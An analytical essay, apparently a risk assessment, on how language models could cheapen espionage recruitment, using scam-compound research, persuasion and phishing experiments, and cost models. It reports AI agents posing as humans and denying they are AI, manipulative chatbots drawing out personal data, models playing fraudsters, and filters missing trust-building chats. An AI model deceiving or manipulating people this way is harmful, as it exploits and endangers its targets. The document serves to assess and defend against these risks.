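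The scam has three stages. Workers first write to large numbers of strangers, often pretending to have a wrong number, and drop anyone who seems poor, sceptical or slow to reply. They then spend weeks or months building trust with the rest, messaging them daily under an invented persona. When a victim seems ready, a senior colleague takes over and introduces the fake investment platform. The platform shows early profits and often lets the victim withdraw a little real money, much as a fake consultancy pays promptly for a harmless first report.

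In one division of about 300 staff in Myanmar, 87 per cent worked on the first two stages, mostly following scripts. The remaining 13 per cent managed the business, laundered the money, ran the technology and handled the last stage. The researchers worked this out from staffing data and from floor plans that trafficking victims drew. Other companies may divide the work differently, but the figure fits the earlier estimate that recruiters spend far more time on correspondence than on first messages.

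From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 insiders they interviewed in that period said staff used ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to polish their tone, translate, and draft replies from the chat history. Fewer than 35 per cent of the insiders described anything closer to automation, such as one worker using a model to keep several conversations going at once. None described software that ran the trust-building stage on its own. The insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because forced labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a model.

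An intelligence service pays its case officers a salary, so software would become cheaper than people much sooner for it than for the scam companies. The companies' other reason for keeping human staff applies at least as strongly to recruiting spies. Insiders consistently said that senior staff handled the last stage, because a mistake in one short conversation could waste weeks of work. Gressel and colleagues expect senior staff to keep this role even if software takes over all the earlier stages.

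### Seven days with a model and a person

The same researchers then tested whether a model could build trust itself. They recruited 36 volunteers, mostly from a university community. Four took part only in a pilot and ten withdrew for reasons unrelated to the study, which left 22. The volunteers believed they were helping with research into how people form relationships online. For seven days they chatted on WhatsApp with two partners, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person, and the other was an AI agent that pretended to be human and ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. Both followed an agenda that the researchers had adapted from scammers' playbooks and limited to friendship.

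On the last day each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The model persuaded 46 per cent of them (about ten people) and the human partner 18 per cent (about four). The volunteers also trusted the model more, on the average of three standard questionnaires (p = 0.007, meaning that a gap this large would appear by chance about seven times in 1,000 if they had trusted both equally). The model did best on emotional trust and the feeling of connection, while its lead on reliability could have been due to chance. Participants sent it 70 to 80 per cent of all their messages, and one called its company "almost addictive".

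Ten people installed the model's app and four installed the person's, which is weak evidence of a difference. Every volunteer dealt with both partners, so a fair test counts only those who installed exactly one app, and we can't work out that number from the two percentages. If all four people who installed the person's app also installed the model's, chance would produce a result this lopsided about 3 per cent of the time. If none of them did, the figure would be about 18 per cent.

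The two requests also differed. The model recommended a productivity app and the person a puzzle app, each with its own pretext, and some people would try a productivity app but not a puzzle app. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who chatted as part of their normal work. Real scammers have months of practice and may face a beating if they miss a target. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge this, and it makes 18 per cent a low benchmark. Some of the model's lead may have come from its being more attentive than an employee with other things to do, but a real recruiter who used a model would have that advantage too.

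After the experiment the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI system, and 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. Guessing would have produced about 11. Gressel and colleagues attributed this to hindsight, and some of it probably was, but the volunteers must have noticed something during the week. One had asked the AI partner whether he was using AI, and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects. The model also forgot a participant's name, and the participant accepted an apology for being forgetful. People explained these signs away until they were told that one partner was an AI. An employer could warn staff in advance, although this experiment did not test whether an early warning works.

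Asking a chat partner whether they are AI is no protection. The researchers set up models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to play a person and asked them questions such as "Are you a bot?", and none disclosed that it was AI. The researchers also generated 250 week-long trust-building conversations. Commercial content filters from three companies did not correctly flag any of them, because the messages were friendly and contained nothing objectionable. An AI company that checks messages one at a time would probably miss a patient spy recruiter for the same reason.

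*Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026) cites the 46 per cent figure as "direct empirical evidence" that AI already outperforms human operators, without mentioning that the operators were university staff or that the task was to install an app. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that a model from early 2025 could keep up a friendship with strangers for a week without being detected, and then get nearly half of them to do a very small favour. The volunteers had promised to chat every day, so the experiment can't show how many people would otherwise have stopped replying.

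### Models against well-paid persuaders

Experiments on persuasion have much larger samples and better human opponents, but their conversations last minutes instead of days.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid 888 people for correct answers on a ten-question quiz. Another 354 people acted as persuaders and earned money whenever a quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for, which was sometimes wrong. Some quiz takers chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of a person. They followed the model's advice 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59.9 per cent for a person's. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, quiz takers still followed the model 45.7 per cent of the time and a person 35.4 per cent, even though they knew that their partner might be an AI and might be unhelpful. In a follow-up,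 a Chinese model, DeepSeek v3, was no more persuasive than people overall but was still somewhat better at persuading quiz takers to choose wrong answers.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with the toughest human opponents in these experiments. It covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, mostly about British policy questions. The human persuaders were ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions) and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best persuaders could win up to £1,000. On a 100-point scale, the debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the models shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The canvassers shifted opinions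 by 6.9 points, and the models by 5.9 points more than the canvassers.

In a final experiment, the canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which their firm had raised money for seven years. The canvassers increased the share of the bonus that people gave by 6.6 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 points.

Much of this advantage would be hard to use in secret. The models wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to the debaters' length and speed, the models did only as well as debaters who had had extra coaching. A supposed consultant who answers every chat message within a second, at more than five times the normal length, will soon make people suspicious. This is less of a problem in email, because the recipient doesn't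 know how long a message took to write. Even at human speed, a model that matches a coached champion in hundreds of conversations at once would be more persuasive in text than most case officers.

Older research is less favourable to the models. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled earlier comparisons and found practically no difference in persuasiveness between models and people (an effect of 0.02, where researchers usually call 0.2 small). Results varied with the model, the subject and the design of the conversation. The 2026 experiments probably found a larger effect mostly because they used better models and let them write more.

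| Experiment | What the persuader wanted | Model | Human | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gressel and colleagues | Install a harmless app | 46% | 18% | 2.5 |
| Liu and colleagues | Choose a wrong quiz answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 1.3 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), against elite debaters | Change a political opinion | 12.9 points | 8.3 points | 1.6 |
| The same, model at human speed against coached debaters | Change a political opinion | 9.7 points | 9.7 points | 1.0 |
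| The same, against canvassers | Donate part of a £1 bonus | 21.3 points | 6.6 points | 3.2 |

The ratios between model and human results are more useful to an assessor than the percentages. The percentages depend on how easy the request was and on participants having agreed to take part, but these factors affected models and people alike. Across very different tasks, models ranged from as persuasive as people to about three times as persuasive. The equal result came from the condition most like a covert chat.

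### What happens over weeks

A recruiter needs someone to stay cooperative for months, but opinions that a model has changed in one conversation mostly change back. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people. A conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message, and 36 to 42 per cent of its effect remained a month later. In the 2026 study, after five to ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months.

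Those people had usually had one conversation of about 15 minutes on each subject. A recruiter writes again the next week, so how fast the effect of one conversation fades matters less than whether the persuader loses influence with repeated contact. The models in the quiz experiment did lose influence. Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about one point with every question, while the humans lost nothing. The drop was largest among people who had caught Claude arguing for an answer they were sure was wrong. Their compliance fell from 72.6 to 60.5 per cent, while people who caught a human persuader doing the same complied as often as before. If this carries over to recruitment, a model that makes one obvious mistake in the third month may lose more influence than an officer would.

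But people can only catch a persuader out if they know the truth. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss five reasoning questions in a row with an AI adviser that had always been right for some and always wrong for others. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation ended up following the reliable adviser 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 21 per cent. Those who did not followed the reliable adviser 38 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 48 per cent, and the researchers found no real difference. Flattery was the tactic most often associated with success.

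Someone who writes reports for a fake consultancy is like the participants who never saw the answers. They get paid and the client is pleased, but nothing in the work reveals who the client is. A security briefing or a colleague's warning can reveal this. The experiment suggests that people adjust quickly once they have the answer, at least when it is as clear as the solution to a puzzle.

Only one of these studies, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), kept the conversations going for a month. People talked regularly with AI systems, some of which the researchers had adjusted to seek a relationship. Those versions made people more attached, although the conversations became less enjoyable over the weeks. Distress at the thought of separation rose by nearly two percentage points a week for everyone, and faster with the relationship-seeking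 versions. A source who no longer enjoys the contact may therefore still find it hard to end. These participants presumably knew they were talking to software, so their attachment did not depend on deception.

### What people give away before anyone asks a favour

A recruiter learns about a candidate's worries, debts and ambitions well before asking for anything. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether a chatbot could do this. The researchers randomly assigned 502 people to chat with one of 12 chatbots, some ordinary and some designed to draw out personal details. The chatbots designed for this collected significantly more. The most effective approach overall was a sympathetic one, which collected a lot even though people rated it as hardly riskier than an ordinary chatbot. The researchers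 ran free models on their university's own computers, so no AI company could have noticed what they were doing.

People in a paid study were talking about themselves, so the results do not show that an engineer would describe an employer's systems. But they are relevant to the personal details that Yeo's Chinese contacts told him to collect, which are the kind that people tell a sympathetic listener. Software could therefore do much of the assessing as well as the chatting. The low risk ratings also suggest a problem for employers that rely on staff to report suspicious conversations, because people seldom report a conversation they enjoyed.

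### From a favour to a crime

Every experiment so far has tested only safe acts, such as installing an app, changing a quiz answer, moving a slider or giving away a few pence. A witting source knowingly breaks the law, harms colleagues and risks prison. No researcher can ethically try to persuade someone to do that, and AI developers' tests stop short of it for the same reason.

Google DeepMind ran one of the largest experiments, reported in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model argued for a policy, an investment or a food supplement, and the researchers compared its influence with that of arguments printed on cards. It did worst on health and best on investments, where it also got more people than the cards did to stake a bonus of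 about £1 on the strategy they had chosen. When told to use manipulative tactics, it used them in 30 per cent of its replies on policy questions, against 9 per cent when given only a hidden goal, but in most comparisons the instruction made it no more effective. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, which fits the CIA trainers' low opinion of blackmail, although this correlation can't show that the appeals put people off. The researchers did not test companionship or romance, the settings closest to a long recruitment.

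Some researchers and most case officers would say that nobody has to leap from a favour to a crime, because a recruiter who starts with something like Burkett's telephone directory asks for only a little more each time. Romance scams are the strongest evidence for this view. Victims begin with small sums, and after weeks of text messages they often send tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars to someone they have never met. A few minutes of conversation may even loosen people's sense of right and wrong. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot discussed an immoral act with people for about five minutes and tried to change how wrong they rated it, and the changes lasted. Judging a stranger's conduct is easier than changing one's own, but a recruiter would also want to start by changing how a person judges such acts.

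The one direct test of small steps is Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, in which models tried to persuade 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, about seven minutes of conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The researchers compared eight strategies, one of which led people through a series of growing commitments. It raised signing by 20.6 points, close to the average of all eight, so gradual commitment worked but hardly better than the alternatives. However, all of the steps came within one short chat, and a recruiter would spread them over months.

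The same experiments are also the best evidence for the opposite view, that small steps find willing people but do not create them. The conversations changed the opinions of people who had disagreed with a petition, but most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported it. Versions of the model that changed more minds did not reliably collect more signatures (the correlation was 0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other, neither distinguishable from zero). If that holds for spying, a persuasive model would mainly activate people who were already bitter, broke or disloyal. Stern, the student who put up posters for Iran, fits this view because he refused arson and murder whatever the price. So does Mallory, who had decided what he wanted before his recruiter did much persuading.

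Scam victims are also a weaker comparison than they first seem. They believe the investment is legal and will make them money, so the scammer doesn't have to overcome their conscience or their fear of the police. Somebody who copies a restricted file for a foreign client usually has to overcome both. The comparison fits an unwitting consultant much better, because the consultant also thinks the deal is legitimate.

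Small steps probably do lead people to become unwitting consultants, and sometimes to break the law without clearly deciding to. An engineer might describe a company's computing clusters in a paid report and only later realise how much it revealed. Copying a set of model weights is much harder to do by accident, so whoever does it has made a decision. There is no experimental evidence that a model can lead people to that decision if they would not have reached it with a human recruiter or alone.

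The two views lead to very different forecasts for a small group of valuable targets. In the earlier example, 500 people could open a file and one in 10,000 would steal it, so the expected number of sources was 0.05. If conversation only finds people who are already willing, a better persuader barely raises that number. But if conversation can make people willing, software could raise it a great deal, because it could spend a year befriending each of the 500, and no service has enough officers to do that. A tenfold rise in willingness would bring the expected number to 0.5, or roughly a 40 per cent chance of at least one source.

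The evidence leans towards the first view for knowing crimes, though not by enough to ignore the second. For the steps up to a paid report, an assessor can reasonably assume that a model does as well as a competent case officer, and also check what happens if it does two and a half times as well. For the step where someone knowingly agrees to steal, it is sensible to assume that a model does no better than a human recruiter. Scam companies have more practice with these conversations than any laboratory, and they still have a person handle the last one.

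## Working out the cost of one recruited source

A recruiter spends money on writing to people, talking with those who answer, and running the few who agree to sell something. Software makes the first two far cheaper. The saving per source depends on what share of the total cost those two steps used to make up, a figure nobody outside an intelligence service has seen. The nearest published figures come from phishing.

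### What a phishing email costs, and what the sums leave out

Heiding and colleagues timed themselves while they researched and wrote to four people without their software. Each person took roughly 34 minutes, with about 23 and a half spent on research and ten on writing. The software did the same work for about four cents in fees to AI companies. Web domains add about a cent per email, because spam filters start blocking a domain after about 100 emails and a new one costs about a dollar. Building the software took some 260 hours, or $16,120 at a machine-learning engineer's rate of $62 an hour.

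To see when that investment pays off, they estimated what one email earns on average. They multiplied the chance of a click by the chance that a click turns into money and by the amount earned, which industry estimates put at $136. Nobody has good data on how often phishing clicks turn into money, so they used conversion rates from marketing, which range from 0.6 per cent for real estate to 7.9 per cent for food and drink, with a median of 2.35 per cent. At the median rate, and with 54 per cent of people clicking, an email earns $1.72. Subtracting the five cents and the cost of a minute of a low-paid worker's time leaves about $1.58.

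The break-even point is $16,120 divided by that profit, or 10,213 targets. It ranges from 2,859 at the highest conversion rate to 54,123 at the lowest. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, assumes an even lower wage and gets a range of 2,832 to 45,860. In both versions, full automation earns more per hour than software with a person checking each email, because the checker's time costs more than the two extra clicks per hundred emails bring in.

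These estimates leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money, as Heiding and colleagues acknowledge. At the median conversion rate, a click is worth $3.20, which buys five and a half minutes of work at the average American wage. A phisher who has to spend longer than that on everyone who clicks will lose money, however cheap the emails are. Stealing a password may take no work after the click, but a recruiter does most of the work after the target replies. The journal version also excludes state espionage from its model, because the payoff is geopolitical and hard to price. An assessor can therefore use this research for the cost of a first message, but has to work out the cost of everything after it separately.

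### Ten recruits, three ways of working

For recruiting, the sum has three terms:

total cost = people contacted × cost per contact + people who reply × cost per conversation + recruits × cost of handling

Every input in this example is an assumption. A service writes to 10,000 people, 10 per cent reply, and 1 per cent of those who reply sell something. That makes 10 recruits, each costing $10,000 to handle.

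The example's reply rate falls between the middle estimate for a tailored message (5 per cent) and the high estimate (20 per cent). The example yields one recruit per 1,000 people approached, which is ten times the starting estimate for people who knowingly send restricted documents. Most of the ten recruits would therefore be paid consultants who don't knowingly send such documents.

A contact made by hand costs $25, or 34 minutes of work at about $44 an hour. A conversation conducted by hand costs $1,000, or 23 hours at the same rate, which is close to the 20 hours per correspondence assumed for the British approaches. With software alone, a contact costs five cents and a conversation $5. In the middle column, an officer checks the software's work, spending about four minutes on each first message and a little over two hours on each conversation.

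| | By hand | Software checked by an officer | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per contact | $25 | $3 | $0.05 |
| Cost per conversation | $1,000 | $100 | $5 |
| 10,000 contacts | $250,000 | $30,000 | $500 |
| 1,000 conversations | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| Handling 10 recruits | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Total | $1,350,000 | $230,000 | $105,500 |
| Cost per recruit | $135,000 | $23,000 | $10,550 |

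Using software alone makes outreach more than 200 times cheaper, but it makes each recruit only about 13 times cheaper, because handling costs the same whether a person or software writes the messages. Handling rises from 7 per cent of the total cost to 95 per cent. Spreading the $16,120 cost of building the tool over the first ten recruits brings the cost of each to about $12,200.

The middle column is closest to what AI companies have seen, since the operator recruiting in Syria still took part in the conversations. It also shows how much a human checker costs. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, modelled propaganda posts and found that once a person reviews the model's output, wages cost far more than computing. The saving was at most about 70 per cent.

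The middle column shows a saving of 83 per cent, but only because it assumes that the software makes an officer ten times faster in conversation, the top of the range Musser considered. If the software only doubled the officer's speed, each recruit would cost $63,000. A service saves much more if it trusts its software enough to stop reading the messages, so it will be strongly tempted to stop.

### How far the prices can be wrong

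Five dollars per conversation looks like a safe estimate. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten current models play the seller in a common marketplace fraud, in which the item is free and the buyer pays only for a delivery that never comes. Models also played the buyers, so the experiment doesn't show how real people would respond. The 1,200 conversations cost at most $18 in total, or 1.5 cents each, including both sides.

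Those chats were short, and the buyers who paid usually did so by the third turn. A recruiter's correspondence lasts months, and the software has to reread at least a summary of it before each reply. Still, $5 per conversation is more than 300 times what Squire paid, and even at $50, a recruit would cost only about $15,000.

The estimate of five cents per contact is probably too high. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of generating one tailored email at 0.2 to 0.4 cents. Its token counts and prices imply just over a cent for GPT-4, still well below four cents. Refusals by commercial models add little to the cost. Eight of the ten models Squire tested played the fraudulent seller in almost every conversation, and one refused every time. Musser found that monitoring by AI companies adds little to a propagandist's costs when they can switch to an open model.

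The prices for work done by hand are less certain. An hourly rate of $44 might suit a Western officer, but Musser collected reports of Russian propaganda workers earning between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour. At $9.53, the 34 minutes cost $5.40 and a 20-hour correspondence costs about $190. Recruiting one source by hand then costs roughly $34,000, only about three times what it costs with software. People who can befriend a foreign engineer in good English presumably earn more than people who post comments, so the rate for most services is probably somewhere between $9.53 and $44 an hour.

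The cost of handling affects the total most, and the $10,000 estimate may well be too low. Korbein Schultz received about $42,000, not counting anyone's time. If handling costs $50,000 per source, a recruit costs $175,000 by hand and about $50,600 with software, so recruiting by hand costs about three and a half times as much, rather than 13 times. Checking recruits also adds to the cost, since some will turn out to be fabricators.

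Software might also be worse than an officer at turning replies into recruits. Dividing the formula by the number of recruits shows how much this matters:

cost of one recruit = cost per contact ÷ share of contacts who become recruits + cost per conversation ÷ share of repliers who become recruits + cost of handling

With software alone, one recruit costs $50 + $500 + $10,000, or $10,550. If automation halves the number of recruits, the first two terms double and each recruit costs $11,100. Even if software were 100 times worse than an officer, a recruit would cost $65,000, less than half the cost by hand. But the service would then have to write to 100,000 people to get one source, and most professions with access to secrets have fewer members than that.

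### Why a scammer wants fewer replies

The cost of a conversation also determines which people a recruiter finds worth talking to. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, asked why emails offering a share of a stolen fortune keep naming the country widely associated with that fraud. In one online collection of such emails, 51 per cent named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34 per cent named some other West African country. Naming a less notorious country would surely bring more replies.

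Herley, then at Microsoft Research, argued that the scammer does not want more replies. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but each person who answers takes hours of correspondence, and most would see through the story before paying. Those who do are false positives, people who take up effort and yield nothing. An absurd story makes doubters delete the email at once, so the few who answer are likely to pay.

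The argument rests on a simple inequality. Suppose a share *d* of people would pay if the scammer worked on them, each of those brings a net gain *G*, and each failed attempt costs *C*. Working on everyone makes a profit only if

*d* × *G* > (1 − *d*) × *C*, which is the same as *d* > *C* ÷ (*G* + *C*).

If one person in 100 would pay, a scammer who contacts everyone needs a gain of at least 99 times the cost of a failure to avoid losing money. When the gain is smaller, the scammer has to pick the most promising people, which is hard when victims are rare. In one of Herley's examples, the gain is nine times the cost, and the scammer has a good but imperfect way of ranking people. The most profitable strategy reaches 82 per cent of potential victims when they are one in ten of the population, but only 34 per cent when they are one in 100. A tenfold drop in potential victims therefore cuts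 the number of actual victims by a factor of 24.

The same inequality applies to the 1,000 people who replied in the worked example, 1 per cent of whom would sell something. At $1,000 a conversation, talking to all of them pays only if each recruit is worth at least $99,000 to the service after its costs. At $5 a conversation, the figure falls to $495. A service that relies on officers therefore has to drop unlikely prospects early, while software can keep talking to someone who might take eight months to agree.

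Scam compounds sort people in this way, because most of their staff's work is conversation. One trafficked worker told Gressel and colleagues that staff had to learn a target's job, family background, hobbies and investment experience in the first few exchanges. The team then decided whether to continue with that person.

Schneier and Raghavan argue in *LLMs and Phishing* (2023) that the labour of persuading people limits scams, so software that does this labour removes the need for an absurd story. A subtler story will work on many more people than one about a Nigerian prince.

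*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result with a formal model of scammers who cannot tell victims from decoys. At the starting price, the simulated scammers abandoned 14 per cent of conversations. When each turn cost an eighth as much, they abandoned none, and the average conversation grew from 9.9 turns to 13.4. But every simulated campaign ended when the scammers ran out of bank accounts for receiving the money. Contacting people eight times faster only made the accounts run out eight times sooner. A spy service's cover companies and personas may run out similarly once targets start reporting them.

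*Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?*, a critique on the site Cognition and Culture, points out that Herley had no figures on which emails succeed. The crude emails may come from beginners who cannot afford anything better, while a few good emails make most of the money. That is a fair objection to his explanation of the Nigerian emails, but the inequality still holds for anyone who pays for failed attempts.

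Without the filter, recruiters may be harder for employers to spot. Some of the warning signs that staff learn, such as ridiculous fees, may have partly helped recruiters by putting off sensible people. The fake consultancy that offered $2,000 an hour may have been filtering in this way, or just clumsy. Recruiters who no longer mind talking to sensible people have no reason to make such offers.

Cheap conversation also weakens one defence Herley suggests, planting decoys to waste the attacker's time. If decoys doubled the number of replies in the worked example, each recruit would cost an extra $100,000 by hand but only $500 with software. In the model by Satyam and colleagues, scammers start to lose money only when 55 to 60 per cent of the people they contact are decoys, which no employer could arrange. Decoys are still useful for finding out who is writing and what they want.

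### People who used not to be worth the trouble

Before language models, many careless people were protected because targeting them individually took too much effort. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Herley distinguished attacks that cost about the same however many people they reach from attacks that take effort for each person. Anyone using the second kind has to target the few people who are worth far more than average and ignore everyone else.

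Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a dog's name. Knowing it may occasionally open the owner's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. With software that researches a person for four cents, the cost no longer far exceeds the value.

In the worked example, approaching one person by hand costs $125, including the one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 conversation. Using software alone costs 55 cents. If one approach in 1,000 produces a recruit, that recruit must be worth at least $135,000 to justify the work by hand, but only about $10,600 to justify the software. Software therefore makes it worthwhile to approach a contractor or junior analyst whose knowledge is worth $30,000 to a foreign service. Cheap outreach probably adds the most approaches among people like these, which fits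 the Five Eyes agencies' warning that people without access to secrets are also targets.

Small organisations lose some protection too. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) argues that attackers have mostly targeted popular software because preparing an attack on a program with ten million users costs far less than 1,000 times as much as preparing one on a program with 10,000. Recruiters face a similar fixed cost when they learn a field well enough to invent a believable client. When an officer had to do the reading, a company with 300 employees may not have justified that effort.

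### Three thousand people with rare access

Automation matters much less when few people can reach the secret. Suppose a service writes by hand to all 3,000 people in the world who have the access it wants. The contacts cost $75,000 and the 300 conversations cost $300,000, for a total of $375,000. The work takes about 7,700 hours, which is under four years of one officer's time. Any state with a serious intelligence service could always have afforded that. Software would cut the cost to $1,650, but the saving would be too small to affect the decision whether to try.

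Herley notes that his inequality no longer limits an attacker who has unlimited resources and places unlimited value on each success, so that attacker goes after everyone. No state is quite in that position, but some come close for a few secrets. They can also absorb losses from bad luck that a scammer often cannot. In another of Herley's examples, each attempt costs $20 and has a one in 1,000 chance of success. A scammer who spends $20,000 on 1,000 attempts still has a 37 per cent chance of finding nobody.

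If a service has not already approached all 3,000 people, expense was probably not the reason. It may have feared exposure, lacked officers who could talk convincingly about the subject, or expected little in return. The last reason is strong, because at the rate assumed earlier of one willing person in 10,000, the chance of getting even one source among 3,000 people is about 26 per cent. Cheaper messages alone do not improve that chance.

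A low price does allow repeated attempts. Ten rounds of approaches to the same 3,000 people would cost $3.75 million and take more than 38 officer-years by hand, while software could do it for $16,500. People's circumstances change, and an engineer who ignored a message in March may have lost a promotion or run into debt by November. But each extra round would bring less than the last, and the 3,000 people, who know one another, would receive 30,000 messages in total and could compare them.

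Officers are scarcer than money. In the 10,000-person campaign, outreach by hand takes about 25,700 hours, or nearly 13 officer-years, not counting the time spent handling sources. If the $10,000 for handling each source all went on an officer's time, it would buy about 230 hours. On these assumptions, 14 officers working by hand could find and run about ten sources a year. If software did all the outreach, the same officers would have time to run about 120, provided that the service could find 120,000 people worth writing to and that no more of them reported the messages than before.

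## What still needs a human officer, and what mass outreach gives away

If software did all the outreach, 14 officers could in theory run about 120 sources a year instead of ten. That estimate assumes that every recruit is genuine and that software can do everything before handling begins. People who have worked in espionage or studied it disagree about how realistic this is.

### Who expects what from software

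SCSP expects the most from automation. It forecasts hundreds of conversations at once and thinks one officer could oversee dozens of developing relationships. In the story that opens its 2025 report, software writes to a foreign researcher from an anonymous account for about a week. When the researcher offers a secure way to stay in touch, an officer posing as a corporate recruiter takes over and arranges a meeting.

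SCSP also wants a named person to answer for every choice of target, every decision to recruit and every risky task. That rule is hard to apply to mass outreach. An officer who spent only five minutes on each of the 10,000 people in the earlier cost example would need more than 800 hours to choose the targets. SCSP wrote the rule for American services and expects rivals to be less restrained. It quotes a Microsoft official who said that China's operatives have less experience abroad than Russia's but "have more AI tools available to try to compensate". The remark comes from an article about propaganda, but an intelligence service short of officers with experience abroad would have the same reason to use software.

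Mulligan argues that AI will make human sources more valuable because it makes other kinds of spying cheaper. Only spacefaring countries once had satellite pictures, and now anyone can buy them. If AI makes other technical methods as widely available, they will give nobody much of an advantage, and services will compete for what only people can tell them, such as a leader's intentions. Mulligan also imagines a government hiding its real phone calls among ten times as many fake ones, so that an eavesdropper could record them all but only an insider could say which were real. If this is right, services will probably use the money they save on outreach to recruit more people. But Mulligan also expects sources to make up more information, and cameras and drones to make it harder for officers to meet them.

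### A paradox in Moscow and Beijing

In *Cyber-enabled tradecraft and contemporary espionage*, Cunliffe (2023) asks whether British and American officers could use the internet to recruit senior officials in Russia and China. Cunliffe concludes that they mostly could not, because of a "tradecraft paradox" (tradecraft means the methods of recruiting and running sources). The more dangerous a method is, the surer an officer must be of a candidate before using it, but in a closely watched state every way of becoming surer is also dangerous.

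During the Cold War, the CIA faced this problem with Adolf Tolkachev, who became one of its few successful sources in Moscow. He offered his services by approaching cars with American number plates at petrol stations. The CIA at first refused to let its officers meet him because it feared that the KGB might already be watching or controlling anyone so conspicuous.

Recruiting through online messages can expose spies, because the state can read many of the messages. Russia requires large companies with servers in the country to install equipment that feeds traffic to its security service, the FSB, and to store the content of messages for six months. Chinese state media have described a low-level source, "Li", whom a foreign recruiter ran for several years over QQ, a Chinese messaging service. Once investigators had narrowed their search, the recruiter's old messages led them to about 40 more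 suspected spies.

Cunliffe applies the paradox only to these two countries and expects recruiters to gain more from the internet elsewhere. Recent American cases support this. Nextgov/FCW's *Now accepting applications — for classified intel* (2026) found that in at least five cases in 2025, the Justice Department announced charges against current or former government staff for passing sensitive information to foreign intelligence services, mainly China's. The first contact was online in nearly all of them. Online first contact is not always recruitment, however, since a volunteer who emails an embassy also makes contact online.

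In an open society, a recruiter can get to know a candidate with little danger. No agency reads everyone's LinkedIn messages, and someone writing from Shanghai does not risk arrest. The recruiter can commission harmless reports for months before asking for anything secret, which an officer in Moscow could hardly do. Cunliffe also says Germany's BfV could barely tell Chinese recruiters from ordinary LinkedIn users. The BfV statement quoted as evidence mentions "infections" and "network connections", so it seems to be about hacking, but the claim is still plausible because a fake recruiter's first message looks much like a real one's.

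Even in open societies, a recruiter who has seen only text risks being deceived about who is writing it. Cunliffe mentions a Russian operative who tried to pressure an American diplomat by email. The diplomat reported it, and American security officials replied in the diplomat's name and arranged a meeting. A security service that cannot read everyone's messages can still do this whenever a target reports one.

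### Checking what recruits say

Few people have the imagination and memory to keep up a false career as a spy. Mulligan points out that a language model can supply much of both. A fabricator can give it some names, an organisation chart and earlier reports, and it will produce new reports consistent with them. Convincing false photographs and documents used to require help from an intelligence agency, but now anyone can make them. Mulligan is also concerned about people who have never been sources. Many officials have titles that suggest access to secrets but know little of interest, and would like a second income.

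Mass outreach is likely to reach many of these people. An officer who picks 200 candidates can check each one's access before writing, but software that writes to 10,000 will often have only a job title to go on. In the worked cost example, software alone produced ten recruits for $105,500. Each useful source costs $21,100 if five of the ten are useful, and $105,500 if only one is.

Even that is less than the cost of recruiting by hand, which is $270,000 per useful source if half of an officer's recruits are useful. Software remains cheaper as long as at least about one in 26 of its recruits is useful. Fabrication therefore removes much of the saving from cheap outreach, but does not by itself make it a bad investment.

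A service can save some of the money by checking recruits early. Suppose it spends $2,000 on checking each of the ten recruits and then handles only the genuine one. It would spend $5,500 on outreach, $20,000 on checks and $10,000 on handling, for a total of $35,500. But the checks require people who know the subject, and they are scarce. Mulligan doubts that most case officers would notice if a contact started talking about recurrent neural networks.

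These calculations also leave out what happens when false information gets through. In 1995 it emerged that, between 1986 and 1994, the CIA had sent the US government reports from people it knew or suspected were working for Moscow. Aldrich Ames had betrayed the CIA's real sources, and the KGB had replaced some and forced others to cooperate. Many experienced officers had worked on those cases. A service with hundreds of sources whom nobody has met would find such deception harder to notice.

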